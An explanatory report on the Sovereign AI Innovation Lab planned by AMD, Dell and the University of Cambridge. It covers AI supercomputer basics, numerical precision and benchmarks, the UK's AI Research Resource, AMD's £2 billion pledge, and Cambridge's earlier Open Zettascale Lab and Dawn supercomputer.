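# The Sovereign AI Innovation Lab at the University of Cambridge

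## Supercomputers, AI chips and the idea of sovereign AI

The Sovereign AI Innovation Lab (SAIL) is a planned laboratory at the University of Cambridge where researchers, public bodies, health organisations and companies would test, develop and deploy artificial intelligence on computers in the United Kingdom. The chip designer AMD, the server maker Dell Technologies and the university announced it on 10 June 2026. According to AMD (2026), the university's Research Computing Service, which runs its supercomputers, will host the lab.

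### How an AI supercomputer works

A supercomputer is a large number of servers, called nodes, that can work together on one problem. In a supercomputer for AI, most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first developed to draw images on screens. A GPU does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few complicated ones quickly. GPUs suit AI because AI models consist mostly of large grids of numbers, and multiplying these grids together splits easily into simple calculations.

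Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is a convenient example because its designers published the plans. In *Isambard-AI* (2024), McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods described a machine of 1,362 nodes with four Nvidia GPUs in each, 5,448 in all. Direct links join the four GPUs inside a node, so a program can treat about 850 gigabytes of memory as one space. A network connects the nodes, giving each one 800 gigabits per second. Large models need a fast network because they do not fit on one node, so the GPUs have to swap results constantly and would spend much of their time waiting on a slow one. The nodes also share about 20 petabytes of storage, from which they can together read up to 2,500 gigabytes per second. The university had 5 megawatts of electricity available, and the suppliers fitted in as many GPUs as that would power.

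To use such a machine, a user submits a job, which is a program together with a request for a certain number of GPUs for a certain time. Scheduling software puts the job in a queue and starts it when enough nodes are free. On Isambard-AI, even opening an interactive notebook in a web browser sends a job to the queue. Usage is usually measured in GPU hours, so a job that occupies eight GPUs for ten hours uses 80 GPU hours.

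Those jobs fall into two broad kinds, training and inference. Training produces a model by repeatedly feeding in examples, measuring the errors in the output and adjusting the model's internal numbers. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected training jobs to hold large parts of the machine for days or months, saving copies of the model as they went so that a fault would not waste the whole run. Inference applies a finished model to new inputs. The internal numbers stay fixed and each request needs little computing, but requests may arrive all day, and people are waiting for the answers. A hospital might train a model once and then run it on every scan for years.

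The difference affects what a government buys. In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry in charge of AI, planned to keep dedicated supercomputers at the core of public computing for training and to supplement them with rented cloud computing, particularly for inference.

### Precision, petaflops and exaflops

Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. Using more bits allows greater precision, meaning a more exact number, but takes up more space. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare this to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 instead of $15 billion. A computer can distinguish about 18 billion billion values with 64 bits, but only 16 with 4 bits.

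A weather simulation advances in many small steps, each starting from the previous result, so rounding errors can build up. According to Dongarra and Luszczek's *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025), simulations in physics, chemistry and biology need 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, while AI can use 32 bits and, increasingly, fewer. Pilz and colleagues describe AI training as moving from 32 bits to 16 in the late 2010s and towards 8 by 2025. Some inference already used 4 bits.

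Shorter numbers mean less data to move and simpler circuits, so a chip can process more of them per second. Engineers measure that speed in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. A teraflop is a million million flops, a petaflop is a thousand teraflops, and an exaflop is a thousand petaflops. Zenith, a supercomputer that Cambridge launched on the day of the SAIL announcement, uses AMD's MI355X GPU. AMD lists the following peak speeds for that GPU, and the right-hand column multiplies them by a thousand.

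| Precision | One MI355X | A thousand of them |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 78.6 teraflops | 78.6 petaflops |
| 32 bits | 157.3 teraflops | 157.3 petaflops |
| 16 bits | 2.5 petaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
| 8 bits | 5 petaflops | 5 exaflops |
| 4 bits | 10.1 petaflops | 10.1 exaflops |

The hardware is the same in every row, but the bottom figure is about 128 times the top one. Most of the gain comes between 32 bits and 16, where the chip becomes sixteen times faster. The MI355X has special units for multiplying grids of short numbers, and without them it is no faster at 16 bits than at 32. "Structured sparsity", in which the chip skips numbers that the programmer has set to zero, can also double advertised figures. With sparsity, AMD lists 10.1 petaflops at 8 bits too.

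A speed in exaflops therefore means little without the precision. Isambard-AI's designers rated it at over 21 exaflops at 8 bits and over 250 petaflops at 64 bits. DSIT's roadmap put the UK's public AI capacity at 21 "AI exaflops" in 2025, with a target of 420 by 2030, but its box explaining the term doesn't state the precision. It is probably 8-bit, since the 21 matches Isambard-AI's rating at that precision.

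### What the TOP500 measures

The best-known ranking of supercomputers, the TOP500, comes out every June and November and ranks machines by a single test, Linpack. The machine has to solve *n* equations with *n* unknowns, where practically every unknown appears in every equation. The operator chooses *n*. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires the solution to take about ⅔*n*³ operations at 64 bits, and the score is that count divided by the time taken. For Zenith, TOP500 records an *n* of 4,644,864 and a score of 34.77 petaflops, or roughly 67 million million million operations in 32 minutes.

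Linpack's rules exclude any program that works at lower precision and corrects the answer afterwards. HPL-MxP, the alternative test that Dongarra and Luszczek present, allows this. The machine does most of the work at about 16 bits, then refines the result until it is as accurate as Linpack's. Machines can rank differently on the two tests. LineShine, a Chinese system with no GPUs, topped the list in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops on Linpack but came only fourth on HPL-MxP, with 7.92 exaflops (TOP500, 2026). In a starker example from Pilz and colleagues, Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku have similar Linpack scores, but Eagle's theoretical speed at 8 bits is nearly seven times Fugaku's because only Eagle has GPUs.

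The list also misses many commercial machines, since owners enter it voluntarily. Pilz and colleagues identified Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI and has 200,000 AI chips, as the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, but no xAI machine is in the TOP500's top ten. They estimated that companies held 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. The United States had about three-quarters of the total, China 15%, and Britain a marginal share. Their data covered only 10 to 20% of world capacity, though they thought the distribution was broadly representative.

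### The companies and public bodies

AMD is an American company that designs processors and GPUs but does not manufacture them; TSMC of Taiwan makes the MI355X. AMD's main rival in AI chips is Nvidia. Four of the ten fastest machines on the TOP500 use AMD's Instinct accelerators, the family that includes the MI355X, and three use Nvidia's. Nvidia is well ahead further down the list. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists 107 systems with Nvidia's Hopper chips and 62 with its older Ampere chips, against 32 with AMD Instinct. Two days before the SAIL announcement, AMD (2026) said it planned to invest up to £2 billion in the UK over five years, so it has a commercial reason to want British researchers to be familiar with its hardware.

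Dell, also American, builds servers around other companies' chips. Zenith uses Dell's *PowerEdge XE9785L*, which takes two AMD processors and eight GPUs, which the buyer can get from either AMD or Nvidia. The Research Computing Service designed and operates Zenith. StackHPC, a small British company, supplies cloud software for the Cambridge machines.

Public money for Zenith came from DSIT and from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national body that funds research. UKRI has £38.6 billion of the £86 billion public research budget for 2026 to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*. In July 2026 the government announced that it would close DSIT and divide its work among other ministries, with AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office and science to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The government's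 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, does not mention the national supercomputing programme that DSIT had been running.

A supercomputer's funder, owner and operator can be different bodies. For example, the energy department funds Sunrise, a fusion research machine with the same design as Zenith, while the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns it and Cambridge operates it.

### The AI Research Resource

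The national programme, the AI Research Resource (AIRR), gives researchers and small companies free time on AI supercomputers. It started in July 2025 with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and Zenith has since joined them. Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs.

Academics, other public researchers and small and medium-sized companies can apply, provided their project takes place in the UK and aims to bring benefits there. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes the routes. Gateway, for newcomers and for trying out code, offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. Rapid Access, for companies developing a product not yet on the market, offers up to 20,000 GPU hours over three months. Innovator, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU hours over six months.

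Larger awards come through occasional calls. One that closed in July 2026 offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI for projects of six or twelve months. The awards included no funding, according to ELIXIR-UK's *Access compute resource for AI x engineering biology research*, so applicants had to pay their staff from other funds.

A full Gateway award would keep one eight-GPU node busy for 52 days. The 1.4 million GPU hours, spread over a year, equal about 160 GPUs running continuously, which is a substantial resource for a university group. Colossus, at its March 2025 size, would provide as many GPU hours in seven hours. Awards of this size are suitable for adapting an existing model or training a specialised one, but are far too small to build a general model that competes with those of the leading companies.

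### What sovereign AI means

Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build and run AI under its own control. Andy Hazell, who works at the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI, explained its appeal with an event from the same week as the SAIL announcement. The American company Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when a US government export order barred all foreign nationals from using them. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. British firms had already begun to build on one of them. Hazell (2026) writes in *UK Sovereign AI* that a country that rents its AI from abroad lets someone else decide whether to switch it off. The models became available again on 1 July (Lawfare, October 2026), but no one in Britain had a say in withdrawing or restoring them.

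An AI system has several layers, including its site, ownership and operation, and a country can control some of them without the others. A machine in Britain is subject to British law and runs on British electricity. Its owner can sell it or put it to another use. Its operator controls it day to day, holds the administrator accounts, decides whose jobs run and can lock a user out.

Control of data is a separate matter, because even if hospital records are stored on a computer in Cambridge, it matters who can read them and whether a foreign court could order a supplier to hand them over. Control of software depends heavily on the licence. Users of open-source code can read it, change it and keep using it after the supplier stops supporting it, while proprietary licences seldom allow all of that.

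Chips are the layer of AI that almost no country can control alone. If the government of a GPU maker's home country bans further exports, GPUs already installed will keep working, but their owners could struggle to get spare parts or a new machine.

People disagree about how many of these layers a country needs. Hazell reports that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, thinks a country can be sovereign without owning them all, as long as it has enough leverage to make its own choices about the technologies that matter. DSIT's roadmap proposed buying from a range of suppliers to avoid depending too heavily on any one. That helps if a chip company raises its prices or falls behind, but much less if Washington restricts exports, because AMD, Nvidia and Intel are all American.

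## What AMD, Dell and Cambridge announced in June 2026

### The launch event

AMD, Dell and Cambridge announced SAIL on Wednesday 10 June 2026 at the official launch of Zenith in the Ray Dolby Centre, the university's new physics building. The university's Vice-Chancellor, Deborah Prentice, welcomed more than 80 guests, including Lisa Su, AMD's chair and chief executive, and James Frith, the minister for digital government. Steve Young, who runs Dell's British business, and Tim Bestwick, the interim head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, also spoke. The launch took place during London Tech Week, an industry conference that the government and several companies had already used to announce AI investments.

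The university's own news article, *DSIT Minister attends launch of Cambridge Zenith AI Supercomputer* (Munson, 2026), gives the fullest account of the day. Speakers presented projects on forecasting Arctic sea ice and diagnosing cancer, which run or will run on Zenith and are not part of SAIL. Frith praised Zenith in published remarks that do not mention the lab. Paul Calleja, the director of the Research Computing Service, came closest to explaining what SAIL is for. According to Calleja, Zenith provides computing for the whole country, Sunrise provides it for a single mission, and SAIL is how the technology keeps developing and reaches people who can use it.

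A lab like this could fill a gap left by the AI Research Resource, whose awards support research projects and last between three months and a year. A hospital that uses an award to build a useful tool has no obvious place to test it afterwards on next year's hardware, or to run it every day for patients.

### The planned work

The university wants the lab to bring together "novel AI technologies", let people test AI under real-world conditions, and contribute to a British software environment for AI that is open source. AMD says the lab will also explore various "deployment models". Neither has described a user's project from start to finish, but the plans are specific enough to work out what one might look like.

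Organisations could use the lab to test new hardware. For example, a hospital that will soon have to replace its servers might have a program, written for Nvidia GPUs, that looks for tumours in scans. It could bring the program to Cambridge with some scans from which patients' names had been removed. Engineers would run the program on AMD's chips, fix whatever broke, and measure how many scans it handled per hour and how much electricity it used per scan. They would also have to check that the results still matched, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently, which might change the category of a borderline scan. The hospital could then show the figures to suppliers. Manufacturers' peak speeds are a poor substitute because they depend heavily on numerical precision and don't measure how this program performs. A tax office could do the same with software that sorts letters.

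A real-world test environment would go further by including problems that a clean batch of scans leaves out. In a working hospital, scans arrive from several makes of scanner, some are mislabelled, the network drops out, and the radiologist wants an answer before the patient leaves. The hospital could bring a copy of its imaging set-up and a few radiologists to try the tool, and learn which faults occur, and roughly how often, before any patient depended on it. A benefits agency could have caseworkers try an assistant on old claims where the right decision is known, and count how often it misled them. Software that diagnoses disease counts as a medical device in the UK, so a tool that passed such a test would still have to meet the regulator's separate requirements before it could be used on patients.

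The software environment consists of the programs that sit between an AI model and the chips, and the tools for installing, scheduling and monitoring the work. The university wants researchers and companies to use it to build AI tools, check them and then run them on a larger scale. A hospital might bring its code and its requirements, such as a log of everyone who has opened a patient's record. It could leave with software to install on its own servers, and its staff could read and change the code without asking Cambridge or AMD. The software could do more than any other part of the planned work for organisations that never use a Cambridge machine. That would require a suitable licence and someone to maintain the software for years, and the partners have not publicly settled either.

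A deployment model, the last item, defines which computers do the work, who runs them and who can see the data. AMD lists several kinds, which would require very different things from the lab.

In the simplest case, a hospital supplies records to train a model, then runs the trained model on its own equipment. AMD also mentions "simulation-assisted" AI and scientific foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data so that others can adapt them to narrower tasks. As an example of simulation-assisted AI, a flood management agency could run several hundred detailed flood simulations at Cambridge and train a model on the results. The agency would take away a model that estimates the next flood much faster than the simulation can.

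Inference is harder for a university to provide. Jobs on a research supercomputer wait in a queue, and the machine shuts down for maintenance, so a live service would need reserved GPUs, a backup and engineers on call at night. There is demand for such a service. Munson reports that the Cambridge Cancer Research Hospital, due to open in 2029, aims to use AI to inform treatment decisions in real time, and that this needs more computing power than the National Health Service (NHS) currently has.

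In a trusted research environment, a hospital would place patient records in a secure system where approved researchers can analyse them but not remove them. The hospital would get back findings, and possibly a trained model, after staff had checked everything leaving the system.

AMD has not said what it means by "secure public-sector AI services", which could be either of two things. An agency might test a service at Cambridge, such as one that answers questions about permits, and then use the tested design in its own data centre. Or it might leave the service running at Cambridge. That would be a much bigger undertaking, because a university department would become a supplier to the government, with people relying on the service even at weekends.

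### Two descriptions of the lab

The two first-hand descriptions of SAIL differ on who leads it. The University of Cambridge calls it a "Cambridge-led public-private initiative supported by AMD and Dell". AMD describes the three as partners, with the Research Computing Service as host, and names no leader.

They also differ on the technology. AMD says a key focus will be "open and interoperable AI infrastructure" built on its own computing platforms and on ROCm, its software for programming its GPUs. The university promises open-source software on sovereign infrastructure and does not tie it to any company's products. The two promises differ slightly because "open source" describes a licence, while "interoperable" describes equipment or software that works with other makers' products. A program can be open source and still run only on AMD's chips.

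This affects what a visiting hospital would learn. If Cambridge leads in practice, the lab could compare AMD's chips with Nvidia's, or with those of British designers such as Fractile, and report which best suits the hospital's work. The phrase "novel AI technologies" is broad enough to allow that. If the lab follows AMD's description, the hospital would mostly learn how well its work runs on AMD hardware. Neither partner has committed the lab to testing rival hardware or ruled it out.

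Dell's role is even less clear. The lab carries its name, but neither description specifies what Dell will do there. Presumably it will supply the servers, as it did for Zenith. The term "public-private" is also vague. The government paid for Zenith and a minister attended its launch, but neither AMD nor the university names a government body as a partner in SAIL or a source of its funds. The university may be the only public partner.

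AMD's announcement is more cautious than its headline. AMD writes in the headline that the partners "Launch" the lab, but in the first paragraph only that they have "announced plans to establish" it. Further down, it writes that SAIL "can serve" as a place to collaborate, "is expected to support" work in several fields and "is intended to work alongside" Zenith and Sunrise, but it describes Sunrise as "being built now". The university tends to write "will", which sounds firmer but is still about the future.

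*AMD supports frontier AI research with University of Oxford* (Sencicle, 2026), a trade-press report from August, is less cautious and counts SAIL among AMD's existing collaborations in the UK. That may be a fair description of the partnership, since the three organisations do work together, but it does not show that the lab has opened.

### The lab's unpublished terms

In June the partners did not announce a budget, opening date, staff number or director for SAIL. They also did not describe its legal form, which could be a part of the university, a contract between the three organisations or a separate company. The legal form would affect public access to information, for instance, because the university has to answer freedom-of-information requests and a company part-owned by AMD and Dell would not.

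Governance is the largest omission for anyone thinking of using the lab. AMD, Dell and Cambridge did not say who will choose the projects or whether the two companies will have a vote. A hospital, for example, would want to know whether it could publish a result showing that AMD's hardware was slow, who would own a model trained on its records, and whether the companies' engineers could see its data while fixing a fault.

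The partners have not announced any hardware for the lab alone. AMD says that SAIL and Zenith will "together" widen access to computing, which suggests that the lab may use Zenith. If so, its users would compete for time with researchers who are awarded it through the AI Research Resource, and someone would have to set the lab's share. The lab is unlikely to use Sunrise, which is reserved for fusion research. AMD and Dell might instead lend or donate a few racks of new equipment, which would be enough for testing but probably not for training a large model on NHS records.

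There has been little news since then. The Research Computing Service's note on the launch, on the University of Cambridge's *Zenith* page, describes 18 months of work to deliver the supercomputer and names SAIL but adds no terms. In *Trust welcomes enhanced AI power to benefit healthcare*, Cambridge University Hospitals, the local hospital trust, hopes that its patients will be among the first to benefit from Zenith. A month later, King's College London's *AI Centre to harness newly-launched Supercomputer's power to drive AI healthcare innovation* (2026) described a partnership to build cancer models from NHS data, also on Zenith. Neither announcement mentions SAIL, although it is supposed to serve organisations like these. Sencicle mentions SAIL in passing in August but gives no project, director or date.

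The plan has not necessarily stalled, since three large organisations can easily take months to agree a contract, and the lab may have begun hiring without publicity. But outsiders can judge SAIL only by the June descriptions. If the partners were counting on government money, they will also have to deal with new ministries, because the government announced DSIT's closure the month after the launch. Frith already held a second post in the Cabinet Office, which is taking over AI strategy, so the partners may know whom to approach there.

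### AMD's £2 billion pledge

Su announced at London Tech Week that AMD would invest up to £2 billion over five years, but the pledge came with few details. It sets a maximum but no minimum. The summary at the top of AMD's press release omits "up to" and gives the figure as a "2 billion pound investment".

The £2 billion is for advanced computing, scientific research and workforce development. The release names new partnerships with Imperial College London and with Oriole Networks, a British start-up that makes optical networks for data centres. It also mentions Zenith, Sunrise and earlier work with the bank JPMorganChase and the quantum-computing company Oxford Quantum Circuits. It does not mention SAIL, so the lab has no stated share of the money.

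AMD did not divide the total by project or year, or explain what counts towards it. It could include cash grants, the salaries of AMD's own engineers in Britain, spending the company had already planned, or donated hardware. Donated hardware is especially hard for outsiders to value, because making a GPU costs much less than its list price.

Spread evenly, the full £2 billion would come to £400 million a year. It is about 55 times the public investment in Zenith, which Hazell puts at £36 million. If AMD spends close to the full amount on British research, SAIL's costs would be a tiny share of the total. But there may be little for new laboratories if most of the money turns out to be for salaries and existing plans.

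Government departments and UK Research and Innovation paid for Zenith and Sunrise, which AMD and Dell supplied. ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition* presents the new Cambridge supercomputer as a result of AMD's deal in its subheading, but correctly lists the public funders in the text. AMD may have contributed in other ways, perhaps with a lower price or its engineers' time, but its release gives no figure for that.

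Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, called AMD's pledge "a major vote of confidence". It came alongside the government's own £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware. Hazell lists three other corporate commitments, all more specific than AMD's. Nvidia's £2 billion, first announced in September 2025, is for British start-ups. BT and the data-centre company Nscale are building AI data centres at three existing BT sites. The cloud company Nebius promised roughly £1.7 billion to bring its AI capacity in the UK to 65 megawatts by 2027, a measurable target of a kind AMD has not set.

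### Imperial, Oriole and Oxford

AMD's other British agreements give some idea of how firm its arrangement with Cambridge is, and the one with Imperial is the most similar. In a separate release on 8 June, AMD (2026) described a "strategic collaboration" on scientific discovery, sovereign AI infrastructure and high-performance computing, with planned programmes in education and training. Silverman's *AMD and Imperial to collaborate on AI-enabled scientific discovery and sovereign AI*, the college's own announcement, says that the two "plan to collaborate". They also intend to look for ways to make AI models and scientific programs run better on AMD's chips and ROCm, which overlaps with what AMD wants from SAIL.

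The work with Oriole is much more concrete. Data usually travels between servers in a large data centre as light through optical fibre, but the switches that direct it are electronic. Each switch has to turn the light into an electrical signal and back, which takes time and energy. Oriole's system, called PRISM, replaces the electronic switches at the core of the network with optical ones, so the data stays as light. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Oriole will combine PRISM with AMD's GPUs and processors in what it describes as the first large AI system on a purely optical network.

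That system is for the Scaling Inference Lab, a £50 million test facility set up by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious, risky research. Oriole Networks' *Oriole to Deploy World's First AI System with Pure Photonic Network* (2026) dates the collaboration with AMD back more than a year. Like SAIL, the ARIA lab is a place to try new AI hardware, but it has a published budget and a narrower problem to solve.

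In August AMD signed a memorandum of understanding with the University of Oxford to support the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which brings together researchers from Oxford, Imperial and University College London. They study, among other things, alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method of working out how to adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Under the memorandum, Sencicle reports, AMD "would explore" providing up to £5 million of computing over the 18 months after BOLD's launch. The computing might come through AMD's own machines, cloud companies, donated hardware or "public-sector collaborations", which might mean using machines that taxpayers have already bought.

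| Partner | Purpose | Money disclosed | Stage when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge and Dell (SAIL) | Testing, developing and deploying AI | None | Plans to establish a lab |
| Imperial College London | Scientific computing, education and training | None | Plan to collaborate |
| Oriole Networks | AMD chips on an optical network | £50 million for ARIA's whole lab; no figure for AMD's part | Work under way for over a year, system still to come |
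| Oxford (BOLD) | Computing for academic AI research | Up to £5 million of computing over 18 months | Memorandum to explore support |

The Oxford memorandum is tentative, and its £5 million is 0.25% of AMD's pledge, but it specifies an amount, a period and what the researchers plan to publish, including software and benchmarks. SAIL had none of these when it was announced in June, although a minister and AMD's chief executive attended.

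### What AMD and the UK stand to gain

AMD has a strong commercial interest in a lab like SAIL, more to improve its software than to sell one more machine. Programmers first wrote much of today's AI code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software. Customers whose code works on Nvidia's chips have little reason to switch, even to a cheaper or faster GPU, because switching means weeks of repairs and the risk of subtle errors, so AMD has to make it easy. At SAIL, researchers would bring real programs, find out where they fail on ROCm and help fix them, and AMD could then offer the improvements to every other customer. Students and engineers would also learn AMD's tools and keep using them in their next jobs.

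Hospitals would be even more valuable customers than universities. Once a hospital has tested a diagnostic tool on one company's chips, changing supplier means testing it again, so an early choice could last for many years. AMD could also point to the NHS when selling to other health services. In return for all this, AMD might have to provide a few racks of equipment and some engineers' time.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) puts Nvidia's income from sovereign AI at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, and counts 25 countries where the company had led or supported the building of AI data centres. Nvidia sells complete packages of integrated chips, networking and software, and trains local people to use them. The survey also covers Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, and finds that such offers often change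 how a country depends on the seller without ending that dependence. It does not cover AMD, but a lab that calls itself sovereign and builds on one American company's platform is open to the same criticism.

For the UK, the best argument for SAIL is that it could reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia, which made all the GPUs in Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine. A government that can only buy from one company has to accept that company's prices and delivery dates, and it can't credibly threaten to go elsewhere if British researchers' programs won't run on anything else. Buying Zenith gave the country some AMD chips, but it didn't get anyone's code rewritten to run on them. If a lab did that work for one hospital and research group after another, AMD would become a real alternative.

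If competition took 5% off the cost of the government's planned £750 million mixed-hardware supercomputer, it would save £37.5 million, slightly more than the public investment in Zenith. Early access to hardware would also help, though neither AMD nor the university has explicitly promised equipment before it goes on general sale. British engineers could report problems while AMD still had time to fix them, and public bodies could find out that a chip didn't suit them before buying it in large numbers. Meinhardt and colleagues advise governments to favour arrangements that widen their choices without cutting them off from the best technology, and give open-source AI as an example. SAIL, as the university describes it, would fit that advice well.

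SAIL would give the UK bargaining power with companies, but a second American supplier would still leave the country exposed to US export controls. Meinhardt and colleagues note that these controls caused long delays to Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

The interests of AMD and the UK partly overlap, since Britain gets a usable second supplier only if AMD gets users. They differ on the terms that nobody has published. AMD benefits from almost any version of the lab that attracts people to its hardware, but the UK benefits much more from one that is free to test competitors' chips, publish unflattering results and write software that also runs on other companies' machines. If the university really leads the initiative, it could insist on all three, and it would be in the strongest position to do so before it signs.

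## Dawn and Cambridge's earlier laboratory with Intel and Dell

The Research Computing Service has hosted a laboratory like SAIL before. In June 2020 Dell, Intel and the university launched the Open Exascale Lab, now called the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab. Intel had the role there that AMD now has in SAIL. Paul Calleja directs both the lab and the Research Computing Service. The lab became the home of Dawn, the supercomputer that preceded Zenith. Three months after Dawn's official launch, the trade press reported that Intel was phasing out the GPU used in it.

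### The Open Zettascale Lab

Dell, Intel and Cambridge had long worked together when Dell (2020) announced the lab. Silicon UK's *Dell, Intel, University Of Cambridge Send High Performance Computing Into Freak Mode* describes an earlier Dell and Cambridge supercomputing centre that also worked with Intel. According to the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab, the three founded the new lab with Pembroke College, Cambridge.

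The original name referred to exascale computers, which reach at least one exaflop. That was five times faster than any machine of the time, according to Dell's release, published in Digitalisation World's *HPC drives global breakthroughs* (2020). "Zettascale" means a thousand times faster than exascale, or about 450 times the Linpack speed of LineShine, which led the TOP500 in June 2026.

The lab's founders wanted to find out what makes such large systems hard to use. Intel (2022) wrote that the lab would then look for remedies, using standard parts and open-source software as far as possible. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab* page lists seven research themes. One is Ethernet, the kind of network found in ordinary offices, which might replace the specialised networks inside supercomputers. Another is oneAPI, Intel's set of programming tools and alternative to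 Nvidia's CUDA. Programmers using oneAPI write largely in SYCL, an open standard for programs that can run on chips from several makers.

Most of the lab's documented output concerns oneAPI. According to the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's *oneAPI Centre of Excellence* page, its engineers have been adapting three large scientific programs: CASTEP for materials science, FEniCS for computational physics and AREPO for cosmology. The page gives no completion dates or speeds for them. The engineers also taught courses, including two days at the Daresbury national laboratory in May 2023. One of them, Arjen Tamerus, presented a paper on CASTEP and oneAPI at a conference in Durham. In June 2024 six research teams spent three days in Edinburgh moving their code to SYCL. Intel's *DiRAC researchers learned about and leveraged oneAPI toolkit* reports that each team could use one Dawn node.

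Dell's launch release also promoted the Data Accelerator, a storage system that Dell, Intel and Cambridge had developed together. It scored nearly double its closest rival in a world ranking of storage speed published in June 2019, a year before the lab opened.

The release included neither a budget for the lab nor details of how the partners would divide the costs. The lab's equipment consisted of Dell servers and Intel chips, but Dell did not say whether the companies donated or sold them. Intel benefited because Cambridge's engineers taught scientists to use Intel's tools and adapted well-known programs to its GPUs. AMD would like SAIL's users to do similar work for ROCm.

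By 2024 Calleja had doubts about the exascale goal in the lab's name. In an interview for Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*, he suggested that exascale machines might be "yesterday's solution to tomorrow's problem", because researchers could train an AI model to do the work of a simulation instead of building an ever bigger machine to run it. Dawn can handle both AI and simulation, so it suited that view better than a machine built only for simulation would have.

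### Dawn's hardware and ranking

The government and the university announced Dawn in November 2023, during the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Dawn has 256 Dell servers, each with two Intel processors and four Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550s, for a total of 1,024 GPUs. Liquid cools the hottest chips by flowing through cold plates attached to them. Data Center Dynamics reports that cooling and other overheads add only 14% to the electricity that the building's computers use.

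The University of Cambridge introduced Dawn as the UK's fastest AI supercomputer. Dell (2023) explained in a footnote that this claim was based on the lab's own comparison with the machines on the June 2023 TOP500, using theoretical peak speeds at 16 bits. Sixteen bits is a sensible precision for comparing AI machines, but theoretical peaks are calculated from the chips' specifications, and the lab was rating its own machine. Data Center Dynamics called the claim "dubious" and pointed out that Intel had not published Dawn's speed at the precisions AI uses.

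Dawn scored 19.46 petaflops on the 64-bit Linpack test, slightly less than ARCHER2, a machine in Edinburgh that dates from 2021 and has no GPUs. Dawn reached only 36% of its theoretical 64-bit speed, while ARCHER2 reached 76%. Haste may partly explain the gap, as Intel said Dawn went from first concept to Linpack run in under six months and was installed in under four weeks. However, the score never changed, though Cambridge had years to enter a better one.

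Dawn fell down the TOP500 list as faster machines joined it. TOP500's *Dawn* entry shows the machine ranked 40th in November 2023 and 92nd two years later. In June 2026, TOP500 (2026) ranked it 111th, four places below ARCHER2.

Public sources do not make clear who paid for Dawn. Data Center Dynamics reports that Intel and Dell offered to fund the first phase in full, and Calleja said Intel had "invested significantly" in it. The university, however, credited UKRI with supporting the machine. Public money did follow. The UK government expected to have invested about £350 million in Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030, but it did not say how much would go to each. The companies' offer matters more for SAIL because it shows that a supplier with few customers may pay a great deal to gain a well-known one.

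Opening Dawn to the public took much longer than installing it. Calleja described it in November 2023 as "deployed and ready to use now". But in July 2024 it was not yet publicly operational, and about 400 of its GPUs were available to a limited group of early users, according to a parliamentary answer by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The full national service began in July 2025, 20 months after the announcement.

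### The second phase

The 2023 machine was meant to be Phase 1. Calleja hoped for a second phase in 2024 with ten times the performance, though the university's announcement qualified this with "if taken forward". The plan seemed firmer by the spring of 2024, when Data Center Dynamics wrote that Phase 2 would arrive later that year and that the government had promised £500 million for it.

A new government took office in July and withdrew £1.3 billion of technology funding on 2 August, a date given in Data Center Dynamics' *University of Edinburgh's vice chancellor lobbies politicians to restore exascale supercomputer funding*. The cuts included £500 million of extra money for the AI Research Resource, as Kelly reported in *£1.3 billion in funding for AI and tech projects scrapped by government*. Kelly does not mention Dawn, but the sum is the same and Dawn was one of the programme's two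 machines, so Phase 2 very probably lost its funding that day.

Phase 2 would have faced difficulties anyway if it depended on the same chips, because Intel had reportedly stopped selling the Max GPU for new systems by then.

### Who used Dawn

By January 2026 Dawn had supported more than 350 projects, according to the government's press release *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*. These projects seem to have been small. If all 1,024 GPUs had run without a break for the six months after the national launch, they would have supplied about 4.5 million GPU hours, or 13,000 for each of 350 projects. That is not much more than the limit for a newcomer's Gateway award. The count may also include projects from the trial period, which would raise the average, but not by enough to train a large model.

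The press release mentions tools that could speed up personalised cancer vaccines by working out which parts of a tumour the immune system should attack, but it doesn't name the researchers or cite a publication. *Minister for AI and Digital Government visits Cambridge*, the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's account of a January 2025 visit, gives more detail about three projects. Bill McGough was developing a tool to find kidney cancers in low-dose scans, which could make screening practical. Zoe Kourtzi's team was combining several kinds of patient data to diagnose Alzheimer's disease earlier. James Brenton was building a system to bring together a cancer patient's records for the doctors deciding on treatment. All three projects were still in development, and the account reports no results from patients.

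Outside medicine, the UK Atomic Energy Authority and Cambridge used Dawn to work on a detailed simulation of a planned fusion power plant. Dawn's Intel GPUs were an advantage for this work because Aurora, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses the same family of GPUs on a far larger scale. The authority could therefore prepare code in Cambridge for joint work with American laboratories.

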